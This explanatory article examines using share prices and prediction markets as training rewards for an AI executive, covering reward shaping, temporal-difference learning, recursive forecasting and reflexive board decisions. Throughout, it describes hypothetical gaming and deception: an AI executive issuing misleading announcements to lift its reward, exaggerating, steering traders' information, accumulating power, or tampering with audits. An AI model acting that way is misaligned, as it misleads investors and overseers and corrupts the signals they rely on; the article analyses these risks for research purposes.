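# Stock prices and prediction markets as reward signals for an AI executive's long-term decisions

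## How a market price could stand in for profit that is years away

An AI executive is an AI system that makes a company's main decisions, such as which products to build and which firms to buy, and aims to maximise long-term profit. Its overseer, such as a board of directors, sets its reward and can overrule or replace it. One proposal for training such a system is to reward it with a market price. This could be the company's share price or the price of a contract in a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose payouts depend on a stated future event or quantity. Both prices move when traders change their minds about events years away, so either could supply a reward long before the profit arrives.

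The proposal addresses a problem with training AI systems to make long-term decisions. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, called the reward signal, and training makes the actions that received high numbers more likely. This requires many actions, each with its own reward. But a company makes few big decisions, and the horizon, the time between a decision and the result that shows whether it was right, can be ten years for a factory or a new drug. By then the developer has replaced the system several times, and thousands of other decisions have affected the same profit figure.

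When a decision's results take a long time to appear, the usual solution is to have a person grade the decision when it is made, which works as long as the person can tell good decisions from bad ones. Evan Hubinger, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people overseeing systems smarter than they are have no reliable ground truth, because the flaws may be too subtle for them to catch. He thought the models of the time were still simple enough for people to review directly.

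Hubinger also gives an AI CEO as his example of a system that developers will want to train on long-run results in the real world. He considers that training dangerous in itself, because gathering resources and influence helps an agent run a business well over years. Rewarding the agent for this week's price change instead might help a little. It would have a short optimisation horizon, meaning that its reward covers only the near future, even though the price depends on profits decades away. But traders may well pay more for a company that gathers power, so the agent could still be rewarded for gathering it.

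### What the prices estimate

A share is a claim on the cash a company will eventually be able to pay its owners. Money that arrives later is worth less now, because an investor could invest today's money in the meantime, so buyers discount it. At a rate of 8% a year, they divide a sum due in ten years by 1.08 ten times. In theory, the share price is the sum of the discounted cash expected in every future year, divided by the number of shares.

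Suppose a company has 500 million shares at $100 each, so it is worth $50 billion. Its AI executive can spend $100 million now on a project with an expected return of $400 million in year 10. Discounted at 8%, that return is worth about $185 million today, so after its cost the project adds about $85 million, or $0.17 a share. In an ideal market, traders who hadn't foreseen the project would bid the share price up to $100.17 the day they heard of it, and the AI executive would get its reward ten years early. The company's accounts for that year would show only the $100 million spent.

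The project's value in that example depends on its expected profit. Suppose it has an even chance of earning $800 million or nothing. It is still worth $85 million today, but a trainer who waited for the result would punish a good decision half the time. An accurate price avoids this because it reflects the quality of the bet and not the luck of the outcome, so it has an advantage over real profit even if nobody minds waiting.

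A prediction contract can depend on the project alone. Suppose it pays $1 if the project earns at least $400 million in year 10, and nothing otherwise. If settlement (when the outcome is known and the contract pays) were tomorrow, a price of 60 cents would mean that traders put the chance at roughly 60%. With settlement ten years off, a trader who also puts the chance at 60% but can earn 8% a year elsewhere will pay only about 28 cents. An overseer who read that price as a 28% chance would be using less than half the trader's actual estimate, so either the contract has to pay interest or the overseer has to correct for the delay.

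Before a decision is made, neither of these prices isolates the value it would add. Conditional markets can do this, because their operators cancel all trades unless a specified decision is made. The Ethereum Blog (2014) gives the example of a bank bailout, with a "yes" market and a "no" market trading the same kind of asset. The bailout doesn't happen, so all "yes" trades are void, and ten years later each unit of the "no" asset pays its holder $26.20. The company could run two such markets in its own shares, one for going ahead with the project and one for not doing so. Prices of $100.17 and $100.00 would put the project's value at $85 million before the company spent any money on it. A set of conditional markets, one for each option, is called a decision market.

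Market prices should be good estimates of value because traders who are right take money from traders who are wrong. Someone who works out the project's value before everyone else can buy a million shares at $100.00, sell them at $100.17, and make $170,000. Someone who misjudges it loses money and has less to trade with next time. Members of a review panel, by contrast, are usually paid the same whether they are right or wrong. Market efficiency is the economists' term for how fully a price already reflects the available information about value, and traders' pursuit of profit should produce it.

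Traders have only a limited incentive to assess the project, though. If a proper assessment costs $5 million, a trader must buy about 29 million shares to earn that back at 17 cents each. That is nearly 6% of the company, and buying so many would itself push up the price. Traders may reasonably ignore a decision this small in a company this large. A contract on the project alone would price it separately from the rest of the $50 billion company, but it needs people willing to take both sides of the trade.

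### Three uses of a price

The simplest approach is to reward the AI executive each day or quarter by the rise or fall in the share price, perhaps after subtracting the movement of the market as a whole. This is much like giving a human executive a grant of shares, and it requires nothing new if the company's shares are already traded. But the price change reflects everything the company did and everything that happened to it, so training has to isolate the effect of a single decision. Hubinger's earlier *AI safety via market making* has a similar structure but replaces the traders with a model. One model predicts what a person will end up thinking about a question. A second model tries to write text that will move the person's view as far as possible from that prediction, and the two repeat this until the prediction settles.

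An overseer can also use market prices to score each proposed decision separately. The AI executive proposes the project, the overseer opens a pair of conditional markets, and the 17-cent gap between their prices becomes the reward for that proposal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) mentions a prediction market as one way for an overseer to produce an approval reward, which is based on an action's expected usefulness and given before its results arrive.

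The overseer can also let prices determine the choice, taking whichever option has the higher conditional price, or replacing the AI executive if the company would trade higher without it. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed choosing policies by decision markets, which he called futarchy, suggests in *Futarchy Details* that a firm could decide this way whether to fire its CEO. Prices used this way can be a check on an AI executive that developers trained without using prices as a reward.

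These uses differ in which price errors they can tolerate. When a system trains on thousands of price changes, random errors partly cancel, so a noisy reward may be tolerable, but a consistent bias remains. If traders always overpay for companies that announce acquisitions, training on the price will teach an AI executive to announce acquisitions. When the price is used to make a single irreversible choice, noise is as harmful as bias because there are no other choices over which random errors could average out.

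### What developers have tried so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of an AI executive trained on a market price in any of these ways. The closest work trains on simulated profit. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated produce wholesaler in which an AI buyer places orders every morning for 90 days. Running short of stock for a restaurant customer costs little that day, but the customer orders less for weeks afterwards. Of 16 leading models, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

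A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, was trained on replays of old runs. Each replay followed an old run up to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and the model then finished the quarter four times from that point. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the old run and 0 otherwise. On a business the model had not seen, the trained version reversed its customer-protection decisions far less often, and quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. Average profit rose by $1,489, but with a standard error of $1,133, the gain is too uncertain to be strong evidence of improvement. The trained model still lost money overall.

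This method depends on a simulator that can run a quarter in far less than 90 days and return to the same morning to try something else. A real company can't do either. Even with the simulator, Bansal and colleagues needed a stand-in for what happens after day 90. Their profit formula writes off stock that won't sell in time and deducts an estimate of the next 28 days' lost orders from customers the buyer let down, so that the buyer can't improve its score by harming the business at the end. They could write that rule because they had also programmed the customers' behavior. Nobody has such a rule for a real company, but its share price might serve instead.

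Several other simulations put AI systems in charge of a company to test them, not to train them, and these also need a final measure of success. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the AI runs a software start-up for 500 days and is scored on the cash left on the last day. Only three models finished with more than the $1 million they started with. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight AI-run companies compete for 500 days and scored each on its final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, minus the company's starting value. GPT-6 Astra gained about $117,000 on average, while five of the eight models lost money. Under either scoring method, a project that pays in year 10 counts as a pure loss. The simulation in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) runs for 132 months, which is long enough to include that payoff, and grades the AI finance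 chief on the company's final valuation. But that valuation comes from a formula, not from traders, and only 16% of runs reached the end without running out of cash.

Outside simulations, the start-up Skyfall AI announced in November 2026 that a system it calls the first AI CEO was running three small online businesses it had acquired. The company reports that monthly revenue at one of them grew 2.3-fold in a quarter. The system attaches a forecast to a proposal, compares the forecast with the result, and revises its model of the business. However, the forecasts are the system's own, and nobody loses money when they are wrong. A human owner still makes the critical decisions.

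Market prices are already used as rewards in training AI forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using prediction-market prices alongside real outcomes, because a forecaster trained on prices alone will struggle to surpass the market. A similar ceiling would apply to an AI executive, which would get no reward for an idea that was better than traders could recognise. Forecasters can instead be trained by waiting for the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores each prediction and fills in the reward once the event has happened, which is practical for events a few days away. *AlphaQuanter* (2025) trains an AI trader on market data to make profitable trades, but for a trader the price is the result itself rather than a stand-in for it.

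### Four doubts

No trial has directly tested an AI executive whose training depends on what traders think of it, so the evidence has to come from related cases. It includes mathematical models of traders and agents, decades of records from companies that people run, and experiments in which somebody deliberately tries to push a price. It also includes comparisons between markets and human judges, and experiments on AI systems, mostly in simulations.

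The most basic doubt is whether the price is accurate enough. Seventeen cents is less than a fifth of one per cent of the share price, and ordinary news often moves large companies' share prices by more than that. Company records can show how well traders judge individual decisions, though mostly big ones such as mergers. The long wait is a separate problem. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that prices became less accurate when the wait for settlement rose from four days to two years. The project here needs ten years.

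Even an accurate price may stop being accurate once the overseer acts on it, which economists call reflexivity. If the project is bad and the overseer has promised to cancel anything that lowers the share price, traders who see the flaw expect the cancellation, so they have no reason to sell and the price stays at $100. The overseer sees no fall and lets the project through. The main guide here is theory, which can be used to determine which promises an overseer can make without destroying the information those promises rely on.

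Another problem is manipulation, which means moving the price without adding to the value it is supposed to measure. The AI executive controls much of what traders know, since it writes the announcements and chooses when to release bad news. It may also be able to trade through others. If a misleading forecast adds 17 cents as reliably as the good project does, and takes less effort, training on the price will favour the forecast. Records of human executives with share-based pay show how often people give in to that temptation, but not how far a more capable system would take it, or what it would do without a person's fear of prison.

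The last doubt is whether a price is a better reward than scores from a group of capable people who read the proposal, perhaps with AI help. A price could be noisy, biased and open to some manipulation and still be the better reward if the people's scores are worse. Most direct comparisons between markets and human judges use questions that settle within months, because researchers can score those.

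## Theory of rewarding an agent with changes in a forecast

Reinforcement learning has a standard method for rewarding an action before its results arrive, and rewarding an AI executive for changes in its company's share price would be a version of it. The method relies on a value function, an estimate of the total future reward an agent can expect from its current situation. If the estimate rises after an action, the action was probably a good one, and training can reinforce it at once. A share price is also an estimate of a future total, but it estimates cash and is set by traders rather than a learning program.

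Researchers have studied rewards of this kind since the 1980s, and their results show fairly precisely when an agent can gain from a false estimate. This depends mostly on how far into the future the agent's rewards count and on what happens at the end.

### Learning from the next forecast

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates temporal-difference learning with a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. An ordinary learning method waits until Saturday to compare each forecast with the weather, whereas temporal-difference learning raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

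Day-to-day changes in a forecast can be used in place of its total error because they add up to that error. Suppose the forecast chance of rain on Saturday is 50% on Monday, 75% on Tuesday, 60% on Wednesday, 80% on Thursday and 90% on Friday, and then it rains, which counts as 100%. Monday's forecast was 50 points too low, and the changes of +25, −15, +20, +10 and +10 also add up to 50. The totals match only because the last number is the actual weather.

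The usual form of the update also allows for rewards along the way and for discounting:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state one step later, and r is the reward the agent receives during that step. V(s) is the current estimate of all future reward from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The learning rate α sets how far to move the old estimate, and the arrow means "replace with". The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the estimate of the value of s made after the step minus the estimate made before it.

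For a company, the step can be one quarter and V the value of a share. If the estimate starts the quarter at $100 and ends it at $108, and the company pays a $1 dividend in between, then with γ = 0.95 the error is 1 + 0.95 × 108 − 100, or $3.60. With α = 0.1, the estimate for a company in the original state rises to $100.36.

In a market, traders revise the forecast, so the overseer doesn't need α. It can use the $3.60 as the AI executive's reward. Many reinforcement-learning systems already do this with their own value functions. One part of the system estimates value, and the errors in its estimates are used to train the part that acts. *Exploiting Distributional Value Functions for Financial Market Valuation* (2024) makes the comparison in the other direction and proposes learning value functions for financial assets.

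The dividend has to stay in the formula because a share price usually falls by about the amount of a dividend when the company pays it. An AI executive rewarded on the price alone would lose about a dollar of reward for every dollar it returned to the owners, so it would learn to hoard cash.

### Why a temporary rise should earn nothing

Extra rewards for apparent progress have gone wrong before. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on each lap.

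Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the ordinary reward at every step leaves the best policies, or rules for choosing actions, unchanged. Here Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor. Without further knowledge of how the environment works, no other form of extra reward can guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

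The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, they come to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over T steps the total is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), however much Φ moved in between. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does next, so it can't affect the choice of action. If Φ stays within bounds, the end term shrinks toward zero as T grows.

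If Φ is a share price, a temporary rise therefore earns the AI executive nothing over the whole period. This holds even if the price is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies whether or not the potential is correct.

Accuracy matters because it determines how far ahead the agent has to look. If Φ equals the true value of each state under the best possible decisions, the best action earns a shaped reward of zero on average, and every worse action earns less than zero. An agent that looks one quarter ahead will therefore choose the same action as one that looks decades ahead. The theoretical case for the proposal is that an accurate price lets an agent with a very short horizon make good long-term decisions.

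The first guarantee is that an accurate potential makes a short horizon safe. The second is that an inaccurate potential is harmless if the agent has a long horizon and also receives the real profit when it arrives. But developers would use a share price because the real profit arrives too late to train on, so they can't rely on the second guarantee when the price is wrong.

Even when the second guarantee holds, it covers only the policy that is best in the end. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. The agents earned the ordinary reward only at the goal. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no clear benefit over no shaping, and more than twice as many agents died in the lava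 early in training. Early failures matter more when the agent runs a company, because a bankrupt company usually can't start over, whereas a simulated agent can die thousands of times while it learns.

### A misleading announcement worth $5

Suppose an AI executive announces a breakthrough that it knows is doubtful. The share price rises by $5 in quarter 1, stays up until quarter 6, and then loses the whole gain when the truth comes out. Nothing else changes, and the discount factor is 0.95 per quarter.

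Each quarter, an overseer could reward the agent with the plain change in price or with the shaped reward, which is γ times the new price, minus the old price. The table shows how much the announcement adds to each reward, with running totals discounted back to quarter 1.

| Quarter | Extra in the price at quarter's end | Running total of plain changes | Shaped reward in the quarter | Running total of shaped rewards |
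|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $5.00 | +$4.75 | $4.75 |
| 2 | $5 | $5.00 | −$0.25 | $4.51 |
| 3 | $5 | $5.00 | −$0.25 | $4.29 |
| 4 | $5 | $5.00 | −$0.25 | $4.07 |
| 5 | $5 | $5.00 | −$0.25 | $3.87 |
| 6 | $0 | $1.13 | −$5.00 | $0.00 |

With plain changes, the agent gains $5 at the announcement and loses $5 five quarters later. Discounting reduces that loss to $3.87, so the agent comes out $1.13 ahead. In effect, it has received an interest-free loan of $5. A discount factor of 0.95 a quarter is steep, equivalent to about 23% a year, but at 8% a year the agent would still keep about 46 cents.

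The shaped formula charges interest on the loan. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaped reward into the plain change and a second term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). In this example, the second term is −$0.25 for each quarter that ends with the price $5 too high. After discounting, the five charges total $1.13.

The charge does not reduce the reward for real value. If a project adds a true $5 to the share price and pays out years later, its value should grow by about 26 cents in the next quarter because the payout is closer. Once discounted, that growth exactly offsets the 25 cents. So an overseer who wants to use price changes should first subtract the return that investors require. Economists do something similar when they calculate an abnormal return, although they subtract the change expected from the market rather than a fixed rate.

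An overseer could make a worse mistake by rewarding rises in the forecast and ignoring falls, as the bicycle's trainers did. The AI executive would then earn $5 every time hype raised the forecast and disappointment lowered it again. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave agents a bonus like this for approaching the goal, with no penalty for retreating, none of the 20 runs learned the task.

### How the agent's horizon changes the gain

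This cancelling requires the agent to still be collecting rewards in quarter 6. An agent with a one-year optimisation horizon stops at the fourth row of the table, when the price is still $5 too high. If it is rewarded with plain changes, it keeps all $5. Shaped rewards leave it with the end term γ⁴Φ(s₄), which is $4.07, so they remove less than a fifth of the gain.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that whenever a training period stops before the task ends, maximising the total shaped reward isn't the same as maximising the total true reward, because the agent's actions influence the final state. An AI executive trained on share price changes over a one-year horizon is therefore learning to maximise the share price at the end of that year.

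The horizon only has to outlast the false price, which may end long before the project pays off. If traders see through most misleading announcements within six quarters, a two-year horizon removes the profit from most of them, even for a factory that pays off in year 10. Falsehoods about the factory itself are harder to deter, because they may be impossible to check until it opens.

But a two-year horizon also gives the agent a reason to keep the price up for two years. If a second announcement can delay the correction until just after quarter 8, the agent keeps $3.32 of its shaped reward. Hubinger thought weekly price rewards might weaken the agent's incentive to gather power, and a longer horizon reduces that possible benefit. A developer who shortens the horizon to weaken that incentive also makes hype more rewarding. MONA has a very short horizon because it reinforces each action only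 by its immediate reward, so it depends entirely on the quality of that reward.

The overseer could leave the horizon short and delay the reward, scoring a decision by the share price two years later, as companies do when they give executives shares that vest late. This would catch the $5 announcement, but it would also delay training by two years, and by then the price would reflect two years of other news.

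### What a real market changes

In the original theorem, Φ is a fixed function of the state, but a share price is not. Even if a company and its plans stay the same, its share price rises when interest rates fall, and it may rise because traders are in a good mood.

A potential that changes over time is the easiest problem to fix. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) used the reward γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached each state. The potentials still cancel, as long as the trainer reads each one when the agent visits the state. They also tested potentials that changed at random and never converged.

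The condition is that the price that closes one quarter must also open the next. An overseer could easily break it, for example by ending one quarter on the day's closing price and starting the next from a monthly average. Replacing the AI system also breaks it. If a new version takes over after quarter 5, the old version keeps $3.87 and its successor takes the $5 loss for an announcement it didn't make.

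Modern training software stores and reuses old experience and rescales rewards during training, which creates more ways to get this wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions under which the guarantees hold despite these practices. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that later work showed one method for converting other rewards into potentials could alter the best policy after all.

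The γ in the shaping formula must also equal the discount factor the agent uses in its own learning. An overseer who rewards plain price changes is setting γ to 1 in the formula. The agent discounted at 0.95, and this mismatch produced the $1.13.

Traders also learn about the agent, which the theorem doesn't account for. An AI executive with an excellent reputation starts with a high share price because traders expect good decisions from it. If they're right, its average shaped reward is zero, and it earns more only by doing better than they expected. This is harmless within one training period, because every action starts from the same price. But an agent whose reward covers several periods, each with a new starting price, could gain by looking bad just before the next period begins.

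Reputation should also limit exaggeration. Traders who have lost money on two exaggerated breakthroughs won't pay $5 for the third. But they can't easily tell which announcements are honest, so they'll discount the honest ones too. An AI executive that reported a real breakthrough in plain terms would then be rewarded with less than the breakthrough was worth, and training would push it to exaggerate just to reach the right price.

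The hardest assumption to replace is that the price eventually returns to its true value. The temporary rise in the example earned the agent nothing because the price did so. If the price is still $5 too high after ten years, the agent keeps a gain with a present value of $2.32 at a discount rate of 8% a year.

If all traders thought as one person, they wouldn't pay too much today for a share that will be worth less tomorrow. A consistent forecaster who expects to put the chance of rain at 70% tomorrow should put it at 70% today, so a chain of forecasts about forecasts gives the same answer as one direct forecast. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows that this rule can fail for the average belief of a group. In its model, traders hold a share briefly and then sell it, so each one cares about what the next buyers will pay. The resulting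 price needn't equal traders' average estimate of the share's final value.

A simplified example shows how this could help an AI executive. Suppose a drug is worth $50 a share, but the company announces that it is worth $60. Traders' private estimates average $50, and each trader weighs the announcement and their own estimate equally. Those who plan to hold the share until the drug's true value is known will pay $55 on average.

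The traders one step earlier, who will sell to those buyers, know that every buyer will have read the announcement, so it affects both their own view of the drug and their view of what buyers will think of it. Their average guess at the selling price is $57.50, and one step earlier still, the average is $58.75. These figures leave out what traders can learn from the price itself, which would change them. Even so, the longer it will be until the truth comes out, the closer the price is to the value suggested by the announcement, which the AI executive writes.

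### Recursive forecasting

An AI forecaster could avoid the averaging problem, because one system would make every forecast in the chain. A comment on *Higher-order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested chaining forecasts for questions that won't resolve until 2050, with each year's market predicting the next year's forecast. Arun gives the fullest version of the idea in *Recursive forecasting*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2026.

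Arun starts from a model that optimizes only for its score on checks made soon after it answers. In an imagined example, its forecasts are excellent up to a month ahead. Its three-month forecasts are more polished and persuasive, but they keep turning out wrong. During training, the developers could check only the short forecasts against events, so they had another model grade the long ones immediately, and the forecaster learned to write what that grader would score highly.

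The remedy is to replace one long forecast with several short ones. For an election on November 7, it would go like this:

1. On August 7, the developers ask the model to predict what it will say in September. The September question will itself be about the October forecast.
2. On September 7, they ask what it will say in October, and reward the August answer by how close it came to the September one.
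3. On October 7, they ask who will win, and reward the September answer by how close it came to the October one.
4. On November 7, they reward the October answer by the actual result.

This is the temporal-difference update with reward r = 0 until the end and discount factor γ = 1, where V(s) is August's forecast and V(s′) is September's. The October model's reward depends on the election result, so it should predict the election as well as it can. The September model has to predict October's forecast, so it should also predict the election as well as it can, and so should the August model. Each answer is rewarded within about a month. Arun mainly intends this to get a capable model to try on long-range forecasts, even before any training on them, so the model has to believe that the developers will really score it this way.

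The true outcome at the end is essential. Arun points out that without it, the model could make any predictions as long as its later ones agreed with them. The developers also have to keep control of the rewards until the outcome is known, or the model may try to please whoever controls them later.

Small biases can also build up along the chain if every forecast leans a little further towards optimism because the model expects the next one to be optimistic. An error that comes from lacking the ability to forecast elections, by contrast, counts only once, however many links there are. A ten-year question with quarterly forecasts has 40 links, so an optimistic bias of one percentage point at each could add up to 40 points. Training should correct much of this bias, because it produces a visible error one link later.

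The proposal is for a system that answers questions, and Arun warns against training another system to get good forecasts from it, calling the method "pretty fragile to optimization pressure". A system with a measurable long-term target may learn to tamper with the measurement. In the post's example, an AI system rewarded when the forecaster expects it to pass a later alignment audit could learn to make the audit come out well without becoming any safer. Arun also suggests that the forecaster might collude with its later versions to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious that problem is.

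The warning would apply to an AI executive rewarded according to its company's share price, because the executive acts between forecasts, gains when they rise, and controls much of the evidence behind them. A market has some protection that a single model lacks, since traders compete with one another and lose their own money when they are wrong, and so have less reason to collude than copies of one model would. But traders still depend on what the company tells them, and competition doesn't help much if they all read the same false report.

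### What the final settlement has to do

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what should happen when training stops at a definite point. In his example, an agent can finish in a place with a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it chooses the place with no real reward for any γ above about 0.1.

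His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. At the last step, the agent then loses everything it gained from a rising potential and keeps only the real rewards. The overseer of an AI executive must therefore at some point subtract the entire last price from the executive's reward and add the real value in its place.

A contract pays $1 if a project reaches its profit target in year 10, and the stake earns interest so that traders don't have to discount the payout. The price starts at 50 cents and rises to 60 and then 70 as the AI executive reports good progress. The project then fails, and the contract pays nothing. The rewards are +10, +10 and −70 cents, for a total of −50. If the overseer had closed the account at the last market price of 70 cents, the total would have been +20.

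Rewarding changes in a forecast is harder with shares because they have no settlement date. A share's true value becomes known gradually through dividends and buybacks, or all at once if the company goes bankrupt or someone buys it for cash. An overseer who rewards an AI executive on the share price alone will always have to base the final reward on a price that may be wrong.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters without learning the true outcome. Forecasters report one after another and see all earlier reports. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. The organisers pay most forecasters by how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, and pay the last few a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen the most information, so their forecast can stand in for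 the outcome. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

That result assumes rational forecasters who start from the same beliefs and whose private information is independent of one another's given the outcome. If an AI executive misled all of them in the same way, each could honestly report what they believe, yet all of them, including the final forecaster, would believe the same falsehood.

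An ordinary market that settles on its own last price has even less to tie that price to the real outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble without fundamental value. The paper also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, in which traders expected to be paid on the actual results. The replications took too long, so the organisers settled the market on its final prices. It got 75% of the outcomes right, but this shows only that expecting a true settlement can be enough to make prices informative.

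Traders' expectation that the contract will pay on the real profit matters a great deal for an AI executive. The settlement can correct the agent's reward directly only if the agent is still in training when the −70 cents arrives, and after ten years it probably won't be. But the settlement can also move money from traders who believed the false reports to those who didn't. If sceptical traders trust that the contract will pay on the real profit and can wait until year 10, they will bet against a doubtful announcement in year 1, and their selling will lower the agent's reward while it is still learning. So the profit figure has to come from someone the AI executive can't influence, such as an outside auditor, and traders have to believe in year 1 that this will still be true in year 10.

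## Theory of prices that overseers act on

Traders who price a company's shares have to guess both what its AI executive has done and what its overseer will do. If the overseer bases that decision on the share price, the price and the decision depend on each other. This reflexivity can make the price useless to the overseer even when every trader is honest and knows the company perfectly.

### A board that learns from the share price

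Suppose a company's shares are worth $80 if the board keeps its bad executive and $100 if the board replaces that executive. Another company's shares are worth $100 under its current executive, who is adequate. Traders who know which company is which, and who expect each board to replace a bad executive and keep an adequate one, will pay $100 for a share of either. A board that sees a price of $100 therefore can't tell from the price whether its executive is adequate or so bad that traders expect a replacement.

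No other price for the first company works either. If its board takes a price of $100 as good news and keeps the executive, the shares are worth only $80, so traders sell until the price falls to $80. But a price of $80 is clear evidence that the executive is bad, so the board appoints a replacement. The shares are then worth $100, and everyone who sold at $80 has lost $20 a share. The board could instead fire the executive whenever the price is $100, but then it would also fire adequate executives.

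Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, worked out when a board can escape this trap. Their model has three dates. At date 0, traders set the share price. At date 1, the overseer looks at the price and its own evidence, then decides whether to intervene. At date 2, the company pays its owners. The fundamental, θ, is the cash the company is expected to earn if the overseer does nothing. Traders know θ exactly, but the overseer sees only a noisy signal, φ = θ + ξ. The error ξ is equally likely to take any value between −κ and +κ, so a small κ means a well-informed overseer.

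The price has to satisfy this condition:

P(θ) = X(θ) + E[I]U(θ)

P(θ) is the share price when the fundamental is θ. X(θ) is what the share would be worth without intervention, and U(θ) is what intervention would add. I is the probability that the overseer intervenes after seeing a particular price and signal, and E[I] is its average over the signals the overseer might receive. For the company with the bad executive, X is $80 and U is $20. If traders are sure the board will act, the price is $80 + 1 × $20 = $100. If they think the chance is one half, the price is $90. The difficulty is that I depends on P, so the price appears on both sides of the equation.

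Intervening also has drawbacks for the overseer, such as a fight with the executive, so the overseer wants to act only when θ is below some cutoff. Bond and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing a chief executive costs the directors themselves the equivalent of 5.6% of the company's value. Directors therefore keep some executives whose replacement would raise the share price. As a result, a company just below the cutoff, where the overseer intervenes, can trade at a higher price than one just above it.

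### How much the overseer has to know already

In the example, the two companies with the same price differ in underlying value by $20, which is the gain from intervention. Suppose the board's own estimate is never wrong by more than $9. It will then put the badly run company between $71 and $89 and the adequate one between $91 and $109. If the price is $100 and the board's estimate is $85, the board knows that it should intervene. The price narrows the possibilities to two, and the board uses its estimate to choose between them. If κ is small enough, this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of prices and decisions in which traders and overseer are both right about each other.

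As κ approaches half the gain from intervention, here $10, other equilibria appear. Traders may expect the board to sometimes fire executives who are slightly better than the cutoff. That expectation raises those companies' share prices, so companies closer together in quality now have the same price. The board's estimate can no longer separate them, so the board does sometimes fire the wrong executive, as traders expected. These extra equilibria have too much intervention when the overseer watches a share price, and can have too little when it watches the price of the company's debt.

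Once κ is above $10, the board's estimates for the two companies overlap, and it can't always act correctly. If κ is larger still, no price satisfies the condition at all. This is easy to prove for an overseer with no evidence of its own. If two different companies had the same price, the overseer would treat them the same way and they would be worth different amounts, so every company would need its own price. But the overseer could then read each company's quality from its price and act perfectly, which would give some different companies the same price. Bond and colleagues interpret the lack of a valid price as a breakdown in trading, in which dealers stop quoting prices for some companies because they would lose money at any price.

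Market information therefore complements the overseer's judgment and can't replace it, even though the traders in this model know everything. This weakens the case for rewarding an AI executive with a price, which was attractive because people can't judge the executive's decisions well. The overseer's own estimate can be fairly rough if the mistake is big, since a board needs only a rough idea of a company to tell $80 from $100. Catching small mistakes takes a much more accurate estimate, and an overseer who could make one would have much less need of a market. If a bad project would take 17 cents off each of 500 million shares, for example, the overseer's estimate has to be within 8.5 cents a share, or about $42 million in total, for a project that pays off in ten years.

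The trap disappears when intervention lowers the value of the shares, as when a regulator quickly sells a bank's assets to repay its depositors. Worse companies then have lower prices, so in theory the overseer can infer θ from the price even if its own evidence is poor. This might apply to a board that halts an AI executive for safety reasons at the owners' expense. But the price would reflect the company's expected cash, which may be high even when the executive is dangerous.

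### What the executive earns for a mistake

The pricing condition also gives the reward for a bad decision. Suppose traders expect no intervention at first, and then the AI executive does something that lowers the fundamental from θ to θ′. If the overseer rewards it with the change in the share price, it receives:

P(θ′) − P(θ) = [X(θ′) − X(θ)] + E[I]U(θ′)

The bracket is the harm the decision would do if nobody corrected it, and the last term is the amount that traders expect a correction to recover. For example, a decision might cost $20 a share if left uncorrected, with a correction recovering all of it. If traders put the chance of a correction at q, the reward is −20 + 20q, or −20(1 − q). The executive then loses $2 for a $20 mistake at q = 0.9, and nothing if traders are certain of a correction. The AI executive is therefore rewarded for the expected repair of its own mistakes, so the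 more reliable its overseer is, the less it learns to avoid them.

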